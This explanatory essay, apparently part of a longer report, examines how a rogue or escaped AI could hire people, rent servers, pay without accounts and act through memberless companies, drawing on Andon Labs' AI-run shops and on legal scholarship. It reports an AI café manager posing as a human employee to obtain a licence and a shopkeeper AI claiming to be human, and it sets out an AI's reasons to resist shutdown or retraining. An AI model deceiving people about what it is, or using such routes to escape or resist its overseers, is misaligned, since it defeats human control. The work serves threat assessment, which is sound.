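Andon Labs replayed the dismissal with seven AI models, three times each. Four recommended dismissal every time. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports that the company concluded the most advanced models would have reached the same decision as Luna, while weaker ones would have hesitated. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra was an exception that never recommended dismissal, and TechFeed reports no explanation.

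Three runs per model is a very small sample. A model that recommended dismissal only half the time would do so in all three runs 1 time in 8. The replays also presented the decision directly, so no model had to identify the need for one unprompted while running a shop for months. Luna had failed to identify that need.

Andon Labs later repeated the exercise with GPT-4o, an older model widely criticized for agreeing too readily with its users. GPT-4o chose dismissal in only 20% of runs. This suggests that some of the leniency comes from training models to please the person they are talking to. A rogue AI might lack this habit and could then be much quicker to dismiss people, though it would still need to remember the rules.

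The search for a replacement produced more worrying results. Luna wanted to hire an applicant who had a confused résumé and had missed an interview. So did the models in all 21 replays, many of which read the applicant's frequent job changes as broad experience. When Andon Labs reminded the models of the problems with the dismissed employee, they advised checking references first in 18 of the 21 runs. Luna could not reach any of the applicant's references, but it still arranged a paid trial shift and again recommended hiring the applicant. The models did the same in 17 of the 21 replays. Andon's staff finally made the hire conditional on at least one reference confirming the applicant's record. None did, so the applicant did not get the job.

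These results are more relevant to a rogue AI than the late arrivals are, because a dishonest employee could steal the stock or go to the police, while a late one loses an hour of sales. The models identified the purpose of the check and recommended it, but most were willing to go ahead after it failed.

### The shop's budget

Luna predicted in April that the shop would make a profit within three months, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. The founders doubted this, and they were right. NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store*, which cites Time magazine, reports that the shop's bank balance fell from $100,000 in March to $61,186 five months later.

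The balance alone doesn't show which costs came out of Luna's budget. Rent for five months is $37,500, nearly as much as the drop of $38,814. If the rent came out of the budget, sales must have covered almost everything else, including the stock, the mural and the wages. Sales of $20,000, for example, would not have covered even the wages for keeping one person in the shop 50 hours a week at $20 an hour, which would have been about $22,000 over the same period. Andon Labs therefore probably paid at least part of the rent or the wages itself. If it paid all of the rent, the shop used up about $76,000 in five months. The fees for running the model may be an additional cost.

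Some of the money went into stock that hadn't sold yet, and new shops often lose money in their first months. Nobody ran a comparable shop with a human manager and the same budget, so we can't tell how much of the loss Luna caused. Luna did make some plainly bad purchases. It ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put the 999 it didn't need on the shop floor.

The sales may also be higher than an AI could expect elsewhere. *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's voice 13 days after the opening, says that some customers came out of curiosity about the AI. A rogue AI that wanted to stay hidden could not attract customers this way.

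### A café in Stockholm and a fridge at Anthropic

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm on April 18, 2026, managed by Mona, an AI agent that runs on Google's Gemini. Business Today's *No human here, AI is the boss! Inside Stockholm’s unusual cafe* (2026) reports that Mona set the menu and handles ordering, finances and supplier contracts. Mona also interviewed and hired the baristas. It offered one applicant higher pay than they had requested, and it agreed when others emailed before their first day to ask for more.

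The baristas soon had to correct their manager, Mona. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon's own account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they warned that the eggs would probably explode. To stop fresh tomatoes from spoiling, it bought 22.5 kg of canned ones for the sandwiches. Mona could have avoided both purchases by first asking the staff, who knew the kitchen. Their warning about the oven did prevent a worse mistake, and a stranger hired to follow one instruction might not have given it.

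The café passed a labor inspection, according to Fortune, but its finances looked poor. In the café's first weeks, Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* reported sales of more than $5,700 and less than $5,000 left of the original budget, though much of the spending had gone on setup.

Andon Labs had earlier worked with Anthropic on Project Vend, in which a Claude model nicknamed Claudius ran a small shop, little more than a fridge and some baskets, in Anthropic's office. Claudius had no employees, but according to Anthropic, it bought physical labor from Andon Labs by the hour and could ask Andon's staff questions for free. The shop lost money, partly because Anthropic employees talked Claudius into selling them tungsten cubes below cost. At one point, Claudius claimed to be a human in a blue blazer.

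Results improved in the project's second phase, and weekly losses became rare. Anthropic had switched to newer models by then, but it had also rewritten the instructions and supplied better tools, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the models. Claudius remained naive about contracts and impostors. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) similarly describes all the company's agents at the time as good at small tasks but poor at planning over long periods, and says none had made a meaningful profit even though staff regularly intervened.

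### Managing without Andon's help

Luna made many real decisions, but people stood behind nearly all the important ones.

| Matter | What Luna did | What Andon's people did |
|---|---|---|
| Premises | Chose the stock, prices and opening hours | Signed the lease |
| Employment | Advertised, interviewed and chose staff | Employed them formally and guaranteed their pay |
| A month without days off | Approved it | Had the approval withdrawn |
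| Dismissal | Recommended it | Raised the question, supplied the missing record and carried it out |
| Replacement | Recommended a doubtful applicant | Required a reference |

Andon's staff also helped with permits and physical operations, according to Corbeels (2026) in *AI-Informed Dismissal*. One employee, Leah Stamm, served as Luna's main human contact. A monitoring system compares Luna's actions with its instructions and alerts the company when Luna breaks them. The shop belongs to a company that Andon Labs owns.

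A rogue AI would have to do without all of this or buy it. The guaranteed pay may matter most. Luna's employees could accept a job from a voice on the phone because a human company owed them wages and they had somebody to complain to. Applicants who learned that no company backed the AI would have good reason to ask for payment in advance or to stay away. Luna's success in hiring shows that an AI can conduct an interview and make an acceptable offer, but it is weak evidence that people would take the same job from one without a company's backing.

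Luna's failures are also an uncertain guide to how well an escaped AI would manage people. Andon Labs designs these experiments to find weaknesses and publishes the entertaining ones, so it is less likely to report weeks when everything went smoothly. An escaped AI might be far more capable than Luna, and better software around the model could reduce the problem of poor memory. For example, a fixed routine of opening the handbook every Monday and counting late arrivals would have caught the attendance problem within weeks.

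A rogue AI also might not need to be a good manager by ordinary standards. Andon Market had to make a profit by selling candles, but an AI with another source of money could run a workshop at a loss for years if it made something the AI needed. The AI could overpay staff and overlook lateness, and people who find their job easy and well paid have little reason to leave or ask awkward questions.

But they will learn a lot about their employer even if they never ask. Someone who works for an AI for months sees its suppliers, habits and mistakes, which a courier delivering one parcel does not. For example, the baristas in Stockholm put Mona's strangest orders on a shelf where customers could see them and called it the "Hall of Shame".

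## Renting infrastructure and acting through a company

People who work for an AI need wages, instructions and often a place to work, and the AI needs a machine to run on. A rogue AI could hire the workers and rent the workspace and the machine, but providers differ in what they require of customers and in how quickly they can cut them off.

| Purchase | What it adds | What the seller usually asks for | How quickly the seller can withdraw it |
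|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting (rented servers) | Somewhere to run programs and keep files | Contact details and a working means of payment | Within minutes of deciding to |
| Phone and email | A way to reach people and get replies | Little for email; in many countries, proof of identity for a phone number | Within minutes of deciding to |
| Payment account | Paying suppliers and receiving income | Proof of identity and, from a company, the names of its owners | A freeze takes minutes; closing the account may take weeks |
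| Premises | Storage, equipment and a place to work | A legally responsible tenant, financial records and a deposit | Weeks or months, since eviction normally requires a court order |
| Lawyers and accountants | Advice, official filings and representation | The client's identity and the purpose of the work | At once for most work; during a lawsuit, a lawyer may need the court's permission |

Sellers of online services can suspend customers quickly because their contracts allow it. Amazon's customer agreement for its cloud services, for example, lets the company suspend an account immediately over a security risk, although it must give 30 days' notice before closing one without a reason. A suspension would stop an AI whose only copy ran on that account.

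A sudden withdrawal does less harm if the AI can quickly find another supplier:

share of time with the service = average time until withdrawal / (average time until withdrawal + average time to replace it)

Suppose, for illustration, that a hosting account lasts 60 days on average and takes 2 days to replace. The AI then has hosting 97% of the time. If a bank account also lasts 60 days but takes 30 days to replace, the AI has one only two-thirds of the time. If the AI lost the bank account, it could also lose its server, because the hosting bill would go unpaid. Most of the other purchases in the table also depend on the bank account.

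In *The Coasean Singularity?*, an economics paper on AI agents as buyers and sellers, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect agents to reduce transaction costs, which are the costs of finding, instructing, paying and checking a supplier. For example, an agent can ask many suppliers for quotes at once. Lower transaction costs would help a rogue AI replace a supplier, but they would not make a bank finish its checks sooner. They also expect AI to make it cheaper to verify identity, which would help sellers.

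The businesses run by Andon Labs' agents show that some sellers ask much less of their customers than others do. Luna, the agent managing the San Francisco shop, registered the shop for trash collection and arranged an alarm system, according to News Anyway. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Luna also hired contractors through Yelp with its company card. Luna sometimes struggled with permits, Petersson admitted in SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026).

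In Stockholm, the AI café manager Mona got a permit for outdoor seating through a police website. Willison quotes Andon as saying that the site did not require BankID, a digital identity that Swedish banks issue to individuals. The police sent back Mona's first application, which included a sketch of a street it had never seen, but approved a later version. When Mona applied for an alcohol license, it posed as an Andon Labs employee because, Observer reports, it expected officials to give priority to a human. Two applications are a small sample, but they suggest that an office that judges only paperwork may not notice that the applicant is an AI.

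Even an AI that knows the law very well would still have reason to hire a lawyer, because American states allow only licensed people to represent others in court, and a company generally cannot appear in federal court without a lawyer. But the lawyer learns what the client is doing, and professional rules forbid lawyers to help clients commit crimes.

### Payment systems built for AI agents

Online card payments normally rely on the cardholder having seen and agreed to the price. When an agent does the shopping, the seller can't easily tell whether the user wanted the purchase, and it is unclear who should bear the loss if the agent made a mistake. In 2025, Google, the card networks and several other companies introduced systems to deal with these problems.

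Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September of that year. Its documentation calls the user's permission a "mandate", a digital record with a cryptographic signature that reveals any later change. If the user is present, the agent fills a basket and the user signs a mandate for those items at that price. If the user will be away, they can sign a mandate in advance with conditions, such as two concert tickets for no more than $200 as soon as they go on sale. The agent can then complete the purchase alone if it meets those conditions. The card network and the bank also receive a record that an agent took part.

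Mastercard's Agent Pay requires agents to register and pass verification before they can pay, and it gives them a token to use instead of the card number. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets an approved agent sign its requests so a shop can distinguish it from a malicious program. OpenAI and the payment company Stripe designed a token that works only with one seller and up to a set amount.

A signed permission protects the user only if somebody compares it with the purchase. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that the retailer should do this at checkout, so that a ban on buying would hold even if the agent had wider access to the account. It also proposes a short-lived reference number, visible only to the companies involved in a job, that would connect their records of it.

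All of these systems connect the agent to a person or company with an account. A rogue AI has no user who could sign a mandate, so it would need somebody to sign one on its behalf. The signature would show that this person had agreed to the purchase, but not that an AI had planned it.

Buyers can pay in digital money without an account. In May 2025, the cryptocurrency company Coinbase released x402, a payment system that works this way. It is named after the web status code 402, which means "Payment Required". When a program requests data or a service from a website, the site replies with this code, a price and an address for the money. The program then sends the request again with a signed payment attached, usually in a stablecoin (digital money whose issuer aims to keep it at a fixed value, such as one dollar). If the payment is valid, the site delivers the data or service without requiring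 the buyer's name.

The legal scholar Shawn Bayern anticipated this kind of independence in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014). He pointed out that trading programs already moved large sums, but through accounts registered to people or companies. He argued that Bitcoin would let software control significant wealth in its own right, and gave the examples of a computer virus and a program that manages a network of vending machines.

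Digital money is less useful for buying human work than for buying data. The issuers of the main stablecoins can freeze a holder's balance. Bitcoin has no issuer who could do this, but many landlords and phone companies don't accept it. The marketplace RentAHuman at first paid people through crypto wallets but later settled payments by card and bank transfer, according to a JURIST commentary. Its author, a lawyer in Iran, signed up as a worker and learned that jobs were not available in his country. An AI that pays through banks can therefore hire only people whom the banks and the platform will pay.

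### What a company can do for an AI

An AI that controls a lot of money still cannot legally own it. Krook notes that the law currently treats AI as software or property. According to JURIST, when an agent posts a job on RentAHuman and a worker accepts, the contract has to belong to someone else, such as the agent's developer, the account holder or the platform.

A company can be the legal party to a rental or purchase. Bayern (2021) uses the example of the limited liability company, or LLC, a flexible American form of business. An LLC can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued in its own name. It can also employ people, act on behalf of others and have others act on its behalf. An LLC that rents a workshop is still the tenant after its manager leaves, and it can sue a supplier that takes its deposit and delivers nothing.

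Limited liability means the owners of a company can normally lose only what they put into it. An AI could benefit from dividing its property among several companies, even though it has no personal savings to protect. A customer injured in a shop run by one company could then claim that company's money, but not normally machines owned by another. Courts can ignore the division if somebody uses it to cheat creditors.

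The AI could instead rely on a human front, who signs in their own name and follows the AI's instructions. This is simpler to arrange, but the lease, the bank account and the stock would legally belong to the front. The front could keep them all or go to the police, and the AI could not sue. Good pay might keep the front loyal for a time. A company owned by the front has the same weakness, because the front can always dismiss the AI.

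### The owners of Andon Market

The website of Andon Market, the San Francisco shop, calls it the city's "first AI-owned boutique" and attributes a quotation to "Luna, Owner". *On Running a Real Business*, the post written in Luna's voice, says that Andon Labs gave Luna "a real lease, real employees, real consequences".

Luna does not legally hold the shop's lease or employ its staff. The founders of Andon Labs signed the lease, as one of them said in Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent*, and Andon Labs is the legal employer. According to News Anyway, the shop is a subsidiary of Vendings and Stuff, which Andon Labs fully owns. Observer reports that Claudius, the AI shopkeeper at Anthropic, chose that name for its own business.

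Luna's total budget was $100,000, which could not have covered the $270,000 in rent due over the three years of the lease. A landlord who looked only at that budget would have had good reason to refuse or to ask for a guarantor.

Luna is like a manager with a company card. If Andon Labs switched it off, the shop would keep its tenancy, stock and workers, and the owners could put another model or a person in charge. The shop therefore shows that an AI can make good use of a company's legal powers, but it is not evidence that an AI could get those powers without human owners or keep them against the owners' wishes.

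### Bayern's company without members

JURIST recounts that in 1986 the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen described a corporation that replaces its workers with machines, lets computers make its decisions and buys back its own shares until nobody owns it. He thought that nothing in corporate law prevented this and that outsiders would hardly notice the change.

In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, Bayern (2019) proposes a way to reach a similar result with an American LLC. Under this proposal, a human founder forms an LLC and becomes its only member (the legal term for an owner). The company adopts an operating agreement, the contract that governs its decisions, committing it to act as a particular program determines. The founder transfers to the company any equipment and intellectual property that the program depends on, and then leaves. The LLC now has no members, but the agreement still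 governs it.

The argument depends mostly on the operating agreement. Ordinary contracts often make a party's duties depend on a fact that no party controls, such as a published price index. A court can enforce such a contract without treating the index as a person. Bayern's *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2017) extends this principle to software, so that an enforceable agreement can give legal effect to whatever state an algorithm is in. Under such an agreement, the company decides to rent a warehouse when the program outputs "rent the warehouse".

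The rights belong to the company rather than the program, but the program determines how the company uses them. In *Memberless legal entities operated by autonomous systems*, a reply from the perspective of Swiss law, Häusermann calls this "de facto legal personhood". Bayern does not require the software to be intelligent, and one of his examples is a simple online broker for cloud computing.

Bayern does require the program's states or output to be verifiable, which roughly means that a court could establish what the program had decided. A rogue AI in hiding would not want a court to examine it, and if several copies disagreed, somebody would have to determine which one the agreement meant. He had in mind software that people set up openly, and his argument fits that case much better.

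### Would the courts allow it?

The lawyer Matthew Scherer, Bayern's main critic, argues that courts would not let an LLC continue after its only member had left. State laws do address the loss of a company's last member, but mainly so that the business can survive a death or departure until somebody takes over. Under the uniform act on which many states base their LLC laws, a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members.

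Bayern reads such provisions as default rules, which apply unless the operating agreement replaces them. The wording gives him some support, because the 90-day rule is not on the uniform act's list of rules that an agreement cannot change. Law scholars writing in Technical.ly likewise find that several states do not require humans to oversee an LLC's operations and that some allow an LLC to have no members. Bayern adds that single-owner companies once looked like the abuse of a loophole but are now commonplace.

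He also proposes two alternatives in case a court insists on members. The founder could set up two LLCs that own each other, which gives each a member without involving a human. Or the company could keep human members under an agreement that makes it nearly impossible for them to change anything. In a shorter essay, Bayern (2019) asks how a company without members differs from one with thousands of members who can act only unanimously. He adds that one permissive state may be enough, because American courts generally apply the law of a company's home state to its internal affairs.

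These alternatives make the dispute over the 90-day rule less important, but they don't settle what a judge would do. Bayern relies on statutes and comparisons with older business forms, not on a court's decision about a company run by software. He is probably right that courts would rarely notice such a company while it paid its bills. But if the company hurt somebody, a judge would have a strong reason to look for a human owner or close it down.

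Bayern accepts that the state or another entitled party could seek to dissolve the company. The company could also lose a lawsuit by failing to respond, so he suggests it should be able to hire a lawyer or keep one on retainer from the start. Dissolution would require the company to stop trading and settle its debts, but it would not delete the AI.

A company without members still depends on people. Its founder has to be willing to give it up permanently. An LLC must have a registered agent, a person or firm in its home state that accepts legal documents for it. To get the federal tax number that employers need, a business must name an individual as its "responsible party". Banks also ask who controls the company. Any of these people could refuse to help, and most would leave a record that investigators could follow.

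### LoPucki's "Algorithmic Entities"

The law professor Lynn LoPucki accepted Bayern's legal argument and found it alarming. His *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) uses that term for companies that no human controls. He argues that a company gives an algorithm an identity, so the algorithm can trade and build up wealth while other people take it for an ordinary business.

LoPucki expected algorithmic entities to prosper first in crime, terrorism and other antisocial activities, because their advantage over companies run by people would be greatest there. Unlike a person who directs a criminal company, a program does not risk prison. Bayern quotes him as writing that "the survival of the human race may depend" on rejecting the premises of Bayern's argument.

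He identified four weaknesses in company law. Algorithms can control most types of company in most countries, not just American LLCs. Companies can quickly move to another legal system. Governments often don't know who controls the companies they register. And because states and countries compete for registration fees, a government that banned algorithmic control would only drive such companies elsewhere.

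The hardest step for a rogue AI may be getting a company's bank, landlord and staff to accept instructions from somebody they have never met, which LoPucki's four points do not cover. A company can move its registration in a few days, but these parties would not automatically follow. LoPucki's points are strongest for a purely online business that takes digital money, and weaker for a workshop with employees.

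### The case for giving AIs contract rights

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that the law should let advanced AIs make contracts, hold property and sue over harm, as companies already can. They propose this for the sake of human safety rather than AI welfare, though LoPucki's fears would seem to rule it out.

Suppose an AI's goals conflict with human goals. Humans would like to switch it off or retrain it, and it would like to stop them. If each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, both will attack, even though both would prefer peace. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise doesn't help if nobody can enforce it, and an AI currently can't enforce one.

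Contract rights would give both sides something to lose. A simplified calculation shows how this could work. If trade is worth *g* to the AI each year, and it values each year at a fraction *d* of the year before, then continuing to trade is worth

*g* / (1 − *d*)

To illustrate with made-up numbers, if *g* = 10 and *d* = 0.95, the total is 200, so trading is better than an attack worth 150. If trade brings in only 5 a year, the total falls to 100 and the attack becomes the better choice. An AI that gained little from human work, perhaps because it had excellent robots, might therefore find peace less attractive.

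Such rights would make it much easier for an AI to buy human work. It could sue a supplier who cheated it, and it would not need a front or a company without members. Workers would also gain, because they could sue an AI customer and claim its property. The risk of losing that property would give the AI a reason to keep its promises.

A rogue AI might not come forward to use these rights. An escaped AI that expected people to delete it as soon as they found it would gain little from an enforceable lease. The argument works best for AIs that people already know about and are willing to tolerate, and those AIs might then have less reason to escape.

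### Ownership and personhood laws in 2026

The United States briefly required most small companies to report their "beneficial owners", the individuals who own at least 25% of a company or exercise substantial control over it. Under the Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed in 2021, companies had to give these names to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes office. The reporting system opened in January 2024.

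In March 2025, FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States from reporting its owners. Only companies formed abroad and registered to do business in a US state must still report, and they can leave out owners who are US persons. An LLC of the kind Bayern describes would not have to report anything. The exemption revived much of the weakness that LoPucki had identified. The earlier rule would at least have required a name, although an AI could have stayed hidden by having a human front supply one.

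When a company opens an account at an American bank, the bank must still generally identify anyone who owns 25% or more of the company, as well as one individual with significant responsibility for managing it. A company could exist in the United States without reporting any human owner to the federal government and still have trouble opening a bank account.

Several states have passed laws against AI personhood. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and Utah barred its government bodies from recognizing AI as a legal person in 2024. These laws rule out the kind of direct rights that Salib and Goldstein want for AIs. They have much less effect on Bayern's proposal, in which the company is the legal person and the AI only determines what the company does. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 addresses that arrangement more directly, since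 it would also forbid AI systems to serve as directors, officers or managers of a company.

The European Union requires companies to record their beneficial owners, who must be human beings, in national registers. If a company cannot identify any, it has to name its senior managers instead. New EU rules that apply from July 2027 will make these requirements more uniform. In 2017, the European Parliament suggested considering a status of "electronic persons" for the most advanced robots, but the EU never introduced one. In 2020, Parliament said that AI systems did not need legal personality.

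British law is stricter about who runs a company. Every company must have at least one human director and must register the people with significant control over it. Since November 2025, new directors have also had to verify their identity, while existing ones have a transition period. These checks can establish that a director is a real person, but not that they make the company's decisions. A director who signed whatever an AI drafted could pass the checks, but would still be personally responsible for a director's legal duties.

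## What hired people cannot supply

A rogue AI could hire hundreds of people through a company with a bank account. How much more it could do with hundreds than with ten depends on the work, because some abilities barely grow with the number of people.

| Kind of work | Example | Effect of hiring ten times as many people |
|---|---|---|
| Many separate pieces | Photographing 1,000 buildings | Nearly ten times as many pictures a day |
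| A search for one good answer | Designing a logo | A somewhat better winning entry |
| Connected pieces | Writing a large program | More output, but also more time spent on coordination |
| A single line of thought | Planning a chess game | Little, unless a newcomer is a stronger player |

Hiring more people can help a search a lot, up to a point. Suppose each freelancer has a 10% chance of solving a puzzle, regardless of how the others do. With ten freelancers, the chance that at least one solves it is 65%, and with 44 it is 99%. But if the puzzle is too hard for any freelancer to solve, hiring a thousand of them doesn't help.

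Hiring more people helps least when the work cannot be divided among them, when coordination takes up much of everyone's time, when the hirer cannot judge the results, or when nobody can write down the necessary knowledge.

### Work that does not split

A task is hard to split if each step depends on the one before, or if one person has to keep the whole problem in mind. *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), Frederick Brooks's book about managing software projects, gives the example of pregnancy, which takes nine months no matter how many women take part.

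The legal scholar Yochai Benkler studied large volunteer projects such as the Linux operating system. He wrote in 2002 that such projects are limited by how well the work divides into modules, how small the pieces are and how much effort it takes to put them together, rather than by their total cost or complexity (quoted in a talk on crowdsourcing, Bernstein 2017). Small pieces matter because each volunteer gives only a little time. An AI that pays wages could hand out much larger pieces, but somebody would still have to put them together.

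A 1999 chess game shows how much a crowd can add to a task that is hard to split. Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, played against "the World", meaning anyone who wanted to vote on the next move over the internet. More than 58,000 people from over 75 countries voted, according to the organizer, Microsoft (1999). They had 24 hours to answer each of Kasparov's moves, and four experts aged 14 to 19 published recommendations. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months.

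Kasparov won *Kasparov versus the World*, but the game was close, so his victory is weak evidence that no number of weaker players can match one great player. No player on the world team was as strong as he was, yet according to Nielsen, Kasparov said he had spent more energy on the game than on any other in his career and often couldn't tell who was winning.

Nielsen gives much of the credit to one of the four experts, 15-year-old Irina Krush. She read the team's online forum, wrote to grandmasters and collected the best ideas in a public tree of moves and replies. From move 10 to move 50, the team always played the move she recommended.

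Most of the voters contributed very little analysis. *The Kasparov-World Match* (Marko and Haworth, 1999) estimates that 90% to 95% of them saw only the experts' recommendations, while a core of 10 to 20 people became regular analysts. Nielsen reports that 2.4% of the votes on one move were for illegal moves. A strong tournament player who commented on Nielsen's essay thought that three grandmasters, each clearly weaker than Kasparov, would be favorites against him if they could analyze together at the match's slow pace.

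The team's coordination began to fail near the end. On move 51, an inferior move narrowly won the vote, and some people claimed to have voted many times. One member then showed that he could supply 5% of the votes by himself. On move 54, the team made the mistake that Marko and Haworth think lost the game. Four moves later, an email failure delayed Krush's recommendation, and the voters chose a move that the forum's analysts knew would lose quickly. By then the position was lost in theory, though Kasparov might have had trouble finding the win.

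One game is not enough to show how much skill a crowd can replace, especially since both sides used chess programs and Kasparov could read much of the team's discussion. But the game does suggest that a few good analysts with a good coordinator contributed more than all the other voters. A rogue AI could hire such analysts and a coordinator. Its results would then depend on how good the best available people are, and hiring more of the others would hardly help.

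### Coordination and the size of a team

Brooks is best known for the rule that adding people to a late software project makes it later. He had managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, and he admitted that the rule was a gross oversimplification. It rests partly on a simple count. If everyone in a group of *n* people may need to talk to everyone else, the number of pairs is

*n*(*n* − 1) / 2

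Ten people form 45 pairs, but 50 people form 1,225. The number of people has grown fivefold and the number of pairs about 27-fold.

New people also need training, which takes up the time of those who already know the work. Suppose ten engineers have 20 person-months of work left and expect to finish in two months. Their manager hires five more, and each newcomer needs a month of full-time training from an experienced engineer. Only five engineers make progress in the first month, which leaves 15 person-months of work. All 15 engineers then need another month to finish it. The project ends on the same day as planned but costs more, and any time the larger team loses to extra meetings will make it late. If the manager had hired the newcomers a year earlier, they would easily have made up for the time spent training them.

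*Flash Organizations* (Valentine, Retelny and colleagues, 2017) describes a Stanford experiment that tested whether software could reduce these costs. Three leaders with no special experience of managing online freelancers each received a budget, six weeks and a program called Foundry, which hired people through the freelance site Upwork. A medical student wanted an app for ambulance crews to send reports to a hospital on the way there. A group of game makers wanted a storytelling card game, and an employee of the consulting firm Accenture wanted a website for planning workshops with clients.

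Foundry organized the freelancers by role, as on a film set. A camera operator and a sound engineer can work together on their first day because each knows what the other's job involves. When a leader added a role, the program emailed suitable freelancers, and the first qualified person to accept could start at once. Hiring this way took a median of about 14 minutes, compared with 15 hours when leaders interviewed people themselves.

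All three projects finished on time. Altogether, 93 freelancers worked 3,261 hours and wrote 52,000 lines of code. The projects cost $89,445, or about $27 per hour of work. Outside experts judged every product at least average in quality for its kind.

The researchers had first tried a simpler, fixed plan that set out every task in advance, but those teams kept failing at open-ended goals. Foundry instead let anyone propose a change to the plan, and the person one level up could accept or reject it. The three projects made 566 such changes, of which only 9.4% came from the leaders and the rest from team leads and ordinary members. For example, the marketing team for the ambulance app decided that a planned page about hiring should describe the app's features instead.

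This is good evidence that somebody with money and an internet connection can quickly assemble strangers to do complex work. It is weaker evidence about cost or speed, because no ordinary teams attempted the same projects for comparison. The researchers had also screened the freelancers with expert-graded test tasks of one to three hours. The Accenture leader had to settle for a less ambitious website when the project risked missing its budget and deadline. The projects were small, with a median of five people working on any given day. Valentine and colleagues expect the method to suit prototypes better than work that needs years of familiarity, such as maintaining Google's code base.

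The leaders could have hired somebody new for every task, but they often rehired people who already knew the project. Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, offers an explanation. He asked why firms exist when people could buy each piece of work separately on the market. His answer was transaction costs, such as finding out prices and negotiating contracts. An employer can replace many of these contracts with one, in which the employee agrees to follow directions within certain limits. This is especially useful when the employer doesn't yet know what work it will need.

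Coase then asked why a single giant firm doesn't produce everything. He suggested that as a firm grows, each additional task may become more expensive to organize, and managers may make worse use of the people they have. A firm therefore tends to grow until organizing one more task inside it costs as much as buying that task from outside. Coase expected the costs of organizing to rise faster when the tasks are spread over many places and differ from one another. A rogue AI that needed couriers in one city, a workshop in another and lawyers in a third would probably face both conditions.

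He also expected better management techniques, such as the telephone, to make firms larger. But he noted that firms would shrink if the telephone helped them buy from outside more than it helped them manage. An AI manager could have either effect. Shahidi and colleagues think AI agents may considerably change what firms make themselves and what they buy. A rogue AI could probably get more work done in either case, but its organization would still reach a size at which one more worker cost more to organize than the work was worth.

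### Results the hirer cannot judge

The principal-agent problem makes a large workforce less useful to a hirer who can't tell good work from bad. Economists call the hirer the principal and the hired party the agent. Here the AI is the principal and a human is the agent, the reverse of the situation that Shahidi and colleagues mostly study. Before hiring, the AI may not know how skilled or honest an applicant is. After hiring, it may not see how hard the person works or whether they follow instructions.

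A small calculation shows how pay and checking work together. Suppose a worker receives a wage *w* and can save effort worth *c* by doing the job badly. The principal detects bad work with probability *p* and then refuses to pay. A worker who cares only about money will do the job properly if

*p* × *w* ≥ *c*

If the wage is $100 and doing the job badly saves $20 worth of effort, the employer has to detect bad work at least 20% of the time to deter it. If the wage is $200, detecting 10% is enough. A rich AI can therefore partly make up for weak checking by paying well. But if it can't recognize bad work at all, no wage is high enough.

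Most people are more conscientious than this calculation assumes. Many take pride in their work, and someone who hopes for further jobs has more to lose than the pay for one job. But pride doesn't help if the worker is honestly mistaken, and high pay attracts unskilled applicants as well as skilled ones.

A buyer who pays for a result doesn't need to watch the worker. The economist Frank Knight thought it would be impractical or very unusual to guarantee people payment for a definite result without directing their work. Coase replied that contractors do a large share of all jobs on such terms. He added that people with good judgment can sell it as advice, and that every business buys advice from many people. An AI could buy both results and advice, but somebody would still have to recognize a good result and choose the adviser.

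Some results are easy to judge even when they are hard to produce. An AI that knows nothing about plumbing can tell whether a tap still drips. The makers of the card game had never written Android apps, so they hired a team lead who had, and they could check whether the finished app recorded stories. Legal and safety advice is much harder to judge, because the client may not learn that a legal opinion was wrong until a court case years later, or that safety advice was wrong until there is an accident.

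The AI could also ask several experts the same question. Suppose each of three advisers answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority will then be right about 90% of the time. But if the AI has chosen badly and each adviser is right only 40% of the time, the majority will be right about 35% of the time, which is worse than asking one of them. Experts with the same training may also make the same mistake. Asking several experts is therefore most useful to a hirer who already has some idea of whom to trust. An AI may lack that knowledge. Luna, for example, recommended an applicant whose references it could not reach.

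### Knowledge that nobody can write down

The philosopher Michael Polanyi used the word "tacit" for knowledge that people can use but cannot fully explain. A skilled cyclist, for example, can't write instructions that would let a beginner ride on the first attempt. Laboratory work depends on such knowledge too. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of laser. He found no one who had succeeded using written descriptions alone. Those who succeeded had been in touch with people who had already built the laser.

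Written knowledge is much easier to buy. When the medical student needed an expert on American privacy rules for health records, Upwork had none. He hired a security engineer in Cairo to study the rules and put the engineer in touch with a university's compliance officer. This worked because the rules were written down and the officer was available to answer questions. The engineer could not have learned a skill that takes ten years of practice this way.

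Instructions also leave things out because the hirer doesn't think to include them. Shahidi and colleagues write that an agent may fail to do what its principal wants either because the principal cannot state all its wishes or because the agent misunderstands the stated ones. They expect better AI models to misunderstand people less often. When an AI gives the instructions, a better model may write them more clearly, but the people who read them will be as prone to misunderstand as people are now.

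The economist Luis Garicano explained how an organization can use knowledge that most of its members lack. In the model that Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, describes, production workers learn to solve the common problems and pass the harder ones up to specialists. This saves a great deal of training, because not everyone has to learn everything. A simplified version of the model gives the number of workers that one specialist can support:

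workers per specialist = 1 / (share of problems passed up × specialist's time per problem)

Suppose each worker faces one problem a day and refers 20% of them to a specialist, who needs a tenth of a day to answer each one. The specialist can then support 50 workers. If the workers learn enough to refer only 10%, the specialist can support 100.

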